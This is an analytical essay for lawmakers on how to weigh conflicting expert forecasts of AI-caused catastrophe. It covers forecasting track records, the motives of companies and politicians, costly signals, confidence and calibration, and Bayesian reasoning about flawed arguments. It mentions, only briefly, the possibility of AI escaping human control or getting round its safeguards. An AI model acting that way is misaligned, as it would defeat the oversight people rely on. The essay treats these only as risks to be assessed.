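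AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Mathematicians had solved only one of these problems in 25 years. In November 2026, little more than a year after the survey, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. This one event doesn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some also gave low figures because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But their forecast erred in the same direction as the tournament's, so a lawmaker might reasonably suspect that forecasts of AI's abilities are still too low.

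The panel's estimates of danger depend heavily on those abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The recent advances make the slow scenario less plausible, but they don't yet establish the rapid one, because a mathematical proof is little evidence about physical work. The forecast also depends on how much the danger would grow if such systems existed, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

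### Failed predictions on both sides

People who doubted that technology would change quickly have made some conspicuous mistakes. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who studies long-term technological trends, fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and estimated that use would level off at around 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. In June 2025, 17 months before the Riemann proof, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, thought the world was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the prize problems.

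Forecasts of very rapid change have failed too. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted, partly from the rate at which coal production doubled, that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Both groups in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen and carbon capture would advance by 2024.

These predictions show that confident people have misjudged the pace of change in both directions. But none of them was about whether AI would cause extinction, and a handful of well-known failures can't show which side is wrong more often. Anyone preparing a brief for one side can find embarrassing quotations from the other.

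In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the predictions by Adams and Modis in a broader argument about long-range technological forecasts. They think disputes about whether AI will transform society depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. Their main example is the rivalry between Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans and machines to merge in the 2040s. Kurzweil took much of his data from Modis's work, yet the two men reached opposite conclusions. Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole grows exponentially, because a new invention takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Modis thinks growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens.

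The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, so past data may fit both equally well. Kurzweil says the two of them disagree only about how long the curves will take to flatten. Choosing between the two views requires an assumption about the future that expertise in today's AI doesn't supply. Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect a transformation carry a heavy burden of argument, because they have to show that machine intelligence is possible and recognisable, that historical patterns will persist, and that exponential growth will continue. Fisher and Severini also want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate.

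This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a particular future inevitable. It helps less with the next few years, because a lawmaker can watch what AI systems do without a theory of all human history. The burden of proof also seems less one-sided than Fisher and Severini suggest. Someone who expects progress to level off soon has to explain why it will happen then, and Modis's internet forecast shows how easily that goes wrong. Historians and philosophers could expose weak assumptions on both sides, but they have no proven record of forecasting the distant future either.

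A committee could still make some use of track records. It could ask all its witnesses for every prediction they made about AI in, say, 2022 and 2023, with the original wording, dates and probabilities, and compare each one with the part of the current claim that it tests. A witness who repeatedly and wrongly predicted that AI would stall deserves less trust when arguing that dangerous systems are decades away. If a witness has announced several dates for disaster and all have passed, the committee should doubt the next one. The committee would still not learn much from either record about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

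## Weighing the interests of those who warn and those who reassure

A lawmaker who learns little from a witness's past predictions can still ask what the witness stands to gain. Several Republicans asked this about the AI companies in autumn 2026 and concluded that warning of extinction helped the companies' business.

### What the companies could gain

The most common suspicion was that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller ones. In Raw Story's *I'm not buying it* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz complained of "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott said people often asked him to regulate them when he was governor of Florida, which he took to mean that they wanted no competition. Despite his suspicion, Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic risk.

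Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies' warnings were meant to create demand for security products that they would sell later. Others think the warnings are a form of advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone could presumably also do ordinary business tasks, and a developer that worries in public looks more responsible than its rivals. *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one expert's opinion that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype.

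*Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026) quotes a letter that Senator Bernie Moreno wrote on 5 October to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Moreno could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings "while warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He noted that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue, and that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. He called Amodei's approach alarmist and complained that it did not tell Americans how AI could defend them against the same threats. The contradiction Moreno pointed out is some evidence about whether Amodei means what he says, but very little about what AI will do.

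Critics on the left have suggested a different motive. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, not because of safety. A company that cuts its spending alone may fall behind, but if all the leading companies slow down together, each can save money and keep its place. Amodei had proposed letting the biggest companies coordinate their pace, and Wimbish and Dayen call the companies' plans for a self-regulatory body "cartelization". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just ruled out selling shares that year, "given everything happening with safety". Wimbish and Dayen suggest that safety could be a convenient explanation for a decision that OpenAI's finances would have forced anyway.

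The motives that critics attribute to AI companies don't fit together easily. A company trying to impress investors with its growth has little reason to ask for a slowdown, and one that wants the government to shut out its competitors should welcome strict rules. Different motives may explain different statements, but a critic who switches between them can explain anything a company does. A lawmaker could instead ask which rules a company supports and whom those rules would burden. A company that asks for requirements only it can afford deserves more suspicion than one that asks for limits on its own largest models.

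### Replies to the charge

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the stories attributing AI warnings to corporate interests are all false, partly because people with no stake in AI companies give the same warnings. He cites the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning on the issue the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

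The survey is good evidence that commercial motives cannot explain all of the worry. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that independent experts are as concerned as company employees, because the figures he gives do not compare the two groups.

Alexander also shows that some of the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked about the risk of an arms race and hoped that AI developers could cooperate. Amodei is therefore very unlikely to have made up the danger to sell Anthropic's products. But business interests may still influence when he repeats the warning and which remedy he proposes, since people can sincerely hold a belief for years and talk about it most when it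 suits them.

Another reply to the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising is that a company gains little by telling customers its product may kill them. Businesses usually deny evidence that they are doing harm, as tobacco companies did for decades with cigarettes and cancer. Warnings also attract regulators' attention and give hostile politicians something to quote, as Moreno's letter shows. Nor does the theory easily explain why Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said that the danger from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, since those are the models Anthropic sells.

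However, a warning of extinction may put investors off less than a warning about faulty brakes would. If faulty brakes ruined a carmaker, investors who had avoided its shares would be spared the loss, whereas avoiding Anthropic shares makes an investor no safer from extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever. This was below the figure that investors had discussed in October, but too many things affect a company's price to tell whether the warnings raised or lowered it.

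### Who gains from reassurance

Those who reassure have interests too, and theirs are often simpler, since most businesses say their products are safe. Marc Andreessen, who thinks the case for existential risk is unscientific, runs a firm that invests in AI companies and would probably lose money if governments restricted them. LeCun has a company to protect. Phil Blunsom, who reassured the House of Lords committee about language models, worked for a company that sells them. None of this shows they are wrong, but a lawmaker who discounts Amodei's warning because of Anthropic's finances should discount their reassurance for the same reason.

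Developers can also try to weaken regulation without publicly discussing the danger. In October the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the Trump administration to explain how its plan for testing advanced AI had changed between May and June. 李 reports their account in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. According to the senators, the original draft required a 60-day government evaluation and let officials block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and the administration made the scheme voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI then reportedly complained to the president, and the testing period fell from 90 days to 30.

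The senators relied partly on press reports, and the order of events doesn't prove that the companies caused the changes. If the account is right, Anthropic opposed a compulsory check on its own models even though it warns of catastrophe. That casts doubt on its sincerity, but also on the idea that it wants any regulation it can get in order to shut out competitors.

The industry also spends money on elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, and Anthropic has funded a rival group that supports stronger safeguards. This gives lawmakers an interest of their own, because their position on AI may affect who funds their campaign or their opponent's.

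Governments have reasons to play down the danger as well. President Trump said he was not worried about AI causing human extinction and feared losing the AI race, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). Budd opposed a slowdown because China was not slowing down. An official who wants to win the race has a motive to believe that racing is safe. But Budd's argument is about what to do, not how likely a catastrophe is, and it could be correct even if the risk were 20%. A lawmaker who hears "China will get there first" should ask whether the speaker also thinks the danger is small, and why.

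Those who warn can have motives other than commercial ones. Charities that campaign on AI risk depend on donors who fear it, and a researcher who has spent ten years studying loss of control would not want to learn that it can't happen. Public fear of AI was also a useful issue for Democrats in the November 2026 election. Some people who reassure, meanwhile, have little to gain from it. Most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament presumably had no stake in AI companies. Each side has some disinterested members, so motives alone cannot explain the disagreement.

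### What a sacrifice adds

Claims are easy to make, so people pay more attention when a speaker gives something up. Economists call this a costly signal, an act with a large downside for anyone who doesn't believe what it conveys. Anyone can say that a restaurant is excellent, but a chef's offer to refund every unhappy customer is more informative, because the chef will lose money unless the food is good.

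Some people who warn about AI have made such sacrifices. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in company shares. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably also gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

Likelihood ratios can show how much a speaker's interests affect the weight of a warning. Suppose a lawmaker starts with a 5% probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, or odds of 1:19. An AI company then issues a warning. If the company would do this 60% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5:19, and the probability is 1.5 ÷ 20.5, or about 7%. Now suppose the warning comes instead from an employee who resigned and forfeited equity, and that such a resignation is four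 times as likely if the danger is real. The odds become 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

The same method works for reassurance. The ratios in this table are all assumptions, and each row starts again from 5%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company warns of catastrophe | 1.5 | 7% |
| An employee resigns in protest and forfeits equity | 4 | 17% |
| An AI investor says there is no danger | ⅔ | 3.4% |
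| A safety researcher gives up a well-paid job to say that the danger is exaggerated | ¼ | 1.3% |

A company's warning and its employee's resignation probably rely on much of the same evidence, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.5 by 4 and conclude that together they justify 24%.

A lawmaker should also find out what the sacrifice was. Kokotajlo risked his equity, which is different from losing it, and Alexander says only that Coxon "probably" made a sacrifice. People who resign in protest may also gain something, such as an audience, a book contract or a job with a campaign group. Employees who speak out and stay may risk very little if their boss agrees with them. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed, so Hubinger's public support for Coxon probably did not endanger his job.

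Signing a public statement can also harm the signer's interests, though usually less. A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier*, captured on 28 July, shows 1,134 employees of AI companies, 267 of them anonymous. Some of those 267 presumably feared the consequences of using their names, which suggests that the other 867 took a small risk. Nearly half of all the signatories (533) worked at Anthropic, where the risk was probably smallest.

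### Sincere people can be wrong

People who make sacrifices for a belief show that they hold it sincerely, but this doesn't make the belief true. In 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller left crops in their fields because they expected Christ to return that October. They were clearly sincere, but their prediction was wrong.

Once a sacrifice has proved that someone sincerely believes in the danger, a larger sacrifice adds no further evidence that the danger is real. Suppose a resignation removes all doubt about an employee's sincerity. The lawmaker then knows that one well-informed person believes in the danger, and must ask how much more often such people would believe in it if it were real than if it were imaginary. If 80% would believe in a real danger and 20% in an imaginary one, the ratio is 4. But people who already feared AI may have chosen to work at a company known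 for its interest in safety. If 90% of its staff would believe in a real danger and 60% in an imaginary one, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the resignation is no stronger evidence than the company's warning.

News of a resignation is also weaker evidence of danger when the companies are large. Suppose the leading developers employ 5,000 people between them, and in any year each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in protest if there is no danger and a 0.4% chance if there is. A person chosen in advance would be four times as likely to resign if the danger were real, which could explain a likelihood ratio of 4. But the press reports on whoever resigns, and among 5,000 people there is a 99.3% chance of at least one such resignation even if there is no danger. If the danger is real, at least one is practically certain. The news that somebody has resigned therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.007,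 and it raises the lawmaker's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 5.03%.

The number of resignations is much more informative. On these assumptions, about 20 people would leave in a year if the danger were real and about five if it weren't, so 20 resignations would be strong evidence of danger and five would be evidence against it. But the real rates are unknown, and colleagues influence each other. In September 2026, Joe Benton resigned from an Anthropic safety team a few days after Coxon. Alexander writes that dozens of people have left AI companies to warn about the danger, but to interpret that number, a lawmaker would also need to know how many people have worked there and how many left for other reasons. No one counts the employees who looked at the same evidence, stopped worrying and stayed.

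### Judging Anthropic by its conduct

Companies can also send costly signals, for example by promising in advance to stop if their systems become too dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seemed to be such a promise. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that the policy meant Anthropic would stop building its systems if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

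On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction risk. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

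The critics treat Anthropic's actions as evidence of whether it means what it says. This is sensible, because a company that feared its own product would be expected to keep a promise to stop. But it might also break the promise if it believed that a less careful rival would take its place. Choe reports in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM* that Benton described this dilemma when he resigned. He wrote that safety researchers feel their companies can either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk doing enormous harm. Representative Troy Downing, a Republican, thought that executives who were "crying gloom and doom" could simply stop work in their own companies, and that since they hadn't, "there's something else going on" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*). His argument would be stronger if one company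 could remove the danger by stopping. Since it can't, sincere and insincere executives might both carry on, so carrying on is only weak evidence of insincerity.

The dropped pledge is better evidence, but mostly about how far to trust Anthropic's next pledge, and it reveals little about the size of the risk. The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the questions in the AI Impacts survey. People with such different views can agree about Anthropic's conduct, but their signatures can't show whether its warnings are true. Some signatories also have their own interests. Verdon, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin of River AI all run or help to run technology companies, some of which may benefit if Anthropic loses customers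 or staff.

### When party replaces judgement

A lawmaker who can't judge the experts or their motives may look at which party is alarmed. By late November 2026, it was becoming easier to tell the parties apart on this issue. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, reported that leading Democrats had demanded new restrictions after Axios described safety alarms inside the AI companies. Trump had already called the threat to humanity a hoax.

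Research on state legislatures suggests how an issue becomes partisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, published by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff in January 2026, draws on a survey emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021, which 129 of them (about 2%) answered. Among those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.

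The parties also differed over whom to listen to. When the legislators ranked seven groups, Republicans placed private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical and social questions, however, both parties ranked academics second on average.

Jacobson and her colleagues then studied how four AI laws passed and identified four things that can set off a party dispute: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it and which older policy area it resembles. In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Insurers testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and some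 of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one. The bills differed in more than their witnesses, since much of the insurance debate was about racial discrimination, on which the parties already had settled positions.

These findings come from a small sample, surveyed before ChatGPT existed, and they concern matters such as policing and hiring, not extinction. In the survey, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to listen to companies. By 2026, however, several Republicans in Congress had dismissed warnings about AI because they came from companies, while many Democrats in Congress were citing company insiders as their best evidence. These are different politicians from those surveyed, so the contrast doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, both parties seem to trust a source partly according to whether they like its message.

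A politician who breaks with the party gives colleagues more evidence than one who repeats its position, since breaking ranks is usually risky. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who chairs the House AI task force, said after Trump's posts that the sooner Congress acted the better, and he feared a "Chernobyl moment". The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong would say so only anonymously, which suggests that disagreeing was risky on that side too. Not everyone follows a party line, however. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Sanders's position did not fully fit the usual division between left and right.

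### An interested witness with a good argument

One of the laws that Jacobson and her colleagues studied shows why a motive doesn't settle whether an argument is right. Idaho's courts could use software to predict whether a defendant was safe to release before trial. In 2019 the state considered making the workings of such software public. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for bail insurers, helped draft the bill and testified for it. His members earn money when defendants need bail, and the software threatened to make bail less common. Clayton argued that nobody could check a system whose methods were a trade secret. A legislator could see that this was a good point without trusting Clayton, and the bill passed unanimously.

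A warning that a company would give whatever the facts should leave the lawmaker's estimate of the danger at 5%. Discovering the motive only removes a reason to believe in the danger. Cruz's suspicion would justify an estimate below 5% only if companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Likewise, learning that a reassuring witness owns shares in an AI company should return the lawmaker's estimate to 5%, not raise it above that.

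A speaker's interests matter most when the listener has to take the speaker's word. Anybody can examine Amodei's argument that competition discourages companies from stopping, or Budd's argument about China. But when a company reports what its unreleased models did in a private test, an outsider with no access to the evidence has only the company's word.

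## Comparing confident claims with admitted uncertainty

Few experts say outright that AI could never destroy humanity, but some firmly dismiss the idea. The economist Tyler Cowen has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", according to a Stanford blog post titled *Tyler Cowen*. Geoffrey Hinton sounded less certain when he left Google in 2023. The editor's introduction to Cowen's *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) quotes Hinton as saying that developers should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He did not say they would fail to control it.

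A listener might side with Cowen simply because he sounds sure of his view, but people who warn of AI risk can sound just as sure. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, an essay on the dispute, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as certain that humanity is doomed and Cowen as thinking that nobody can know. Lawmakers will hear both certainty and doubt from each side, and they need to judge how much either counts as evidence.

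### The confidence heuristic

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. It is often reasonable, since someone who gives directions without hesitating probably knows the town better than someone who keeps changing their mind. The habit works best when speakers have learned from past mistakes how sure to be, and when they gain nothing by exaggerating.

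Research on eyewitnesses suggests that it also matters when the speaker became confident. Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a 2025 analysis by the memory researcher John Wixted of more than 900 exonerations in which a witness had identified the wrong person in court. Wixted's team found reports of the first identification in 208 cases. The witness had confidently picked the innocent suspect at that stage in only 18 of them. The other 190 witnesses had hesitated, picked somebody else or said that the suspect wasn't in the line-up. Witnesses can therefore end up accusing someone in court whom they had at first doubted or passed over, though these figures can't show how often a confident first identification is right, because they come only from overturned convictions. A committee might similarly ask an AI expert for the first estimate they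 wrote down, before they had spent years defending it in public.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in some earlier experiments advisers earned a reward when their listeners got the right answer, which gave them a reason to be honest about their doubts. Many professional advisers instead earn money when people take their advice, whether or not it is good. The incentives of a witness from a company or campaign group are usually closer to those of these professional advisers.

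Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested how people judge advisers when confidence is no guide to accuracy. In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. If one says 70% and the other says 95%, both are predicting a rise, so they are right or wrong together.

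Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the research, reports that two-thirds of the students would rather have hired that adviser, although both advisers had been right equally often about the 24 stocks. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought each had made.

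People judge a confident source more harshly once they see that its confidence was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In the first experiment, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The main witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half of the versions the witness got the time of the theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was.

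In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. They then learned that both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. Only the confident witness had been sure about the mistaken detail, and people now found the other witness more credible. Later experiments by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggested that listeners care whether a witness had good reason to be sure, and not only whether the witness was right.

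### Why visible errors are rare in this dispute

Participants in the 2007 study lost faith in the confident witness because the researchers showed them the witness's error. Sah and colleagues tested what happens when nobody points out the error. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser sounded either sure or unsure, and was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's figure, with 100% meaning they adopted it completely.

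| What participants learned about the adviser's accuracy | Sure adviser | Unsure adviser | Accurate adviser | Inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result after each photograph | 72% | 63% | 82% | 53% |
| Nothing | 93% | 60% | 77% | 79% |

When participants could see the results, an adviser's accuracy determined how much they listened, and the small advantage of sounding sure was not statistically significant. When they couldn't see the results, they followed sure advisers much more than unsure ones, and accuracy made no difference.

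Another group could check whether the adviser had been right, but had to give up a lottery ticket each time. Among those with an unsure adviser, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure adviser. So sounding sure persuaded people and made them less likely to check, even when the adviser was wrong every time.

A lawmaker listening to forecasts of extinction is mostly in the position of the group that learned nothing, because no event before the vote can show that a forecast for 2100 was wrong. Some errors do become apparent, as when AI improved at mathematics faster than experts had forecast, but a witness can usually reply that such a mistake doesn't affect the argument about control. Errors are clearest when someone announces a date for disaster, or says that AI will never do a particular thing, and turns out to be wrong. Careful experts avoid such statements, so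 the most informative failures tend to come from the least careful people on each side.

Checking also takes effort in Congress, where the senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong considered it a waste for staff to study AI extensively. If lawmakers behave like the students, they will check only the claims of hesitant witnesses and accept those of confident ones.

### An unsure manner and an uncertain forecast

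"I'm not sure" and "the chance is between 5% and 20%" both express uncertainty, but listeners react to them differently. An expert who gives the range may be quite sure that nobody could justify a narrower one.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the speaker's manner from the content of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, they thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not think less of advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice than the one who claimed certainty. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain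 Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably".

The same researchers later tested whether people would act on such advice by adding a confidence interval, a range meant to show how precise an estimate is, to an adviser's forecast (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023). In all but one of their studies, participants leaned towards using the adviser's forecast instead of their own more often when it included the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

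Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on public trust for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. One was a preregistered replication, for which researchers publish their plan in advance. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, stating uncertainty as a number made people less sure of the fact, as it should, but did not make them lose trust in its source.

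These findings are hard to reconcile completely with those of Price and Stone, whose students preferred the adviser with bolder probabilities. People may accept uncertainty more readily when they can see that nobody could be certain. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* offers some support for this. In its experiments, people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than very confident ones, unless the situation seemed highly predictable. Advisers also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next.

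A committee could find it useful to notice whether a witness is more confident about some claims than others. The evidence about capability, goals, control and severity varies widely in quality, so a witness who is equally sure about all four probably hasn't thought about them separately. But a clever witness could fake the variation, and admitting doubt doesn't prove good judgment. Someone who says the risk is anywhere between 0% and 100% can never be wrong, but has told the committee nothing it can use.

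Most participants in these experiments were ordinary people considering everyday questions such as stock prices and sports results. None of the studies tested how a legislator reacts to a range of probabilities for human extinction. Still, the results give experts little reason to hide their doubts behind a falsely precise figure. Stating the range plainly and explaining it should be safer than apologising for it.

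### How policymakers read a margin of error

A listener may trust an expert who admits uncertainty and still fail to use the information. The economists Vivalt and Coville studied this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). They surveyed 400 people involved in making policy, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and other officials from government agencies, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. The survey was about development programmes, such as payments to poor families and free school meals, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

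Participants first assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented study results that were two percentage points better or worse than they had expected. Each result came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none. Finally, they assigned their probabilities again.

A precise study should change a person's mind more than an imprecise one, and probability theory says by how much:

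new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of the old belief ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study)

The variance measures how spread out the possible values are, so it is larger when someone knows less. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds a rise of 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, then k is ½ and the new estimate should be 3. If its variance is 9, then k is 1/10 and the estimate should rise only to 2.2. Someone who ignores the study's margin of error might move to about 2.6 in both cases.

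Vivalt and Coville found that participants were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals and changed their minds more after good news than after bad news. Together, these habits could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, and to give it a 95% confidence range that was 31% too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. But the researchers did not handle the new evidence significantly better, so a committee can't assume that its specialist advisers avoid these errors.

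A lawmaker who remembers the AI experts' median of 3% from the 2022 tournament but forgets how widely their answers varied makes a similar mistake. The effect of the preference for good news is harder to predict, because a legislator who wants AI to bring growth might welcome a low estimate, while one who has campaigned for regulation might privately welcome a high one. Vivalt and Coville didn't study either situation.

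They found that people paid more attention to precision when shown a study's sample size than when shown the equivalent confidence interval, which suggests a partial remedy. In *Variance neglect*, an account of an earlier draft, Vivalt says preliminary results suggested that people mainly misunderstood the intervals, rather than ignoring or distrusting them. An adviser briefing a legislator on AI risk should therefore probably explain what a range means, for instance by saying that one in four of the tournament's AI experts gave a figure above 12%.

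### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a carefully stated range usually depends on the expert's reasoning being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) show in *Probing the Improbable* why this matters most for extreme claims. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument has no serious flaw. To estimate the overall chance of the catastrophe, the reader also has to allow for the possibility that the report is wrong.

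The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the total risk is the sum of two parts:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose an expert says that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. A lawmaker thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. Imagine a million arguments that look equally good. About 990,000 are sound, and a one-in-a-million risk produces about one catastrophe among them. The other 10,000 are flawed, and a 1% risk produces 100 catastrophes. That is 101 in a million, or about one in 10,000:

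(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

The lawmaker's estimate should be about 100 times the expert's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong.

The rule works in the other direction for people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose another expert puts the risk at 99%, and the lawmaker sees a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is:

(0.99 × 0.7) + (0.05 × 0.3) = 0.708

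The estimate falls to about 71%. That is still alarming, but the lawmaker now sees a 29% chance of survival instead of the expert's 1%. Less extreme forecasts change less. Under the same assumptions, a claimed risk of 10% falls to 8.5%.

### Where the assumed numbers come from

Both examples depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimated that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate should be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were minor, such as rounding mistakes.

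An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the situation or in the underlying theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Arguments about AI catastrophe rarely involve much calculation, so they are more likely to fail in the model or the theory. An expert who offers reassurance may have overlooked a way for an AI to get round its safeguards, while one who warns of catastrophe may be relying on a theory of machine goals that doesn't fit the systems people build.

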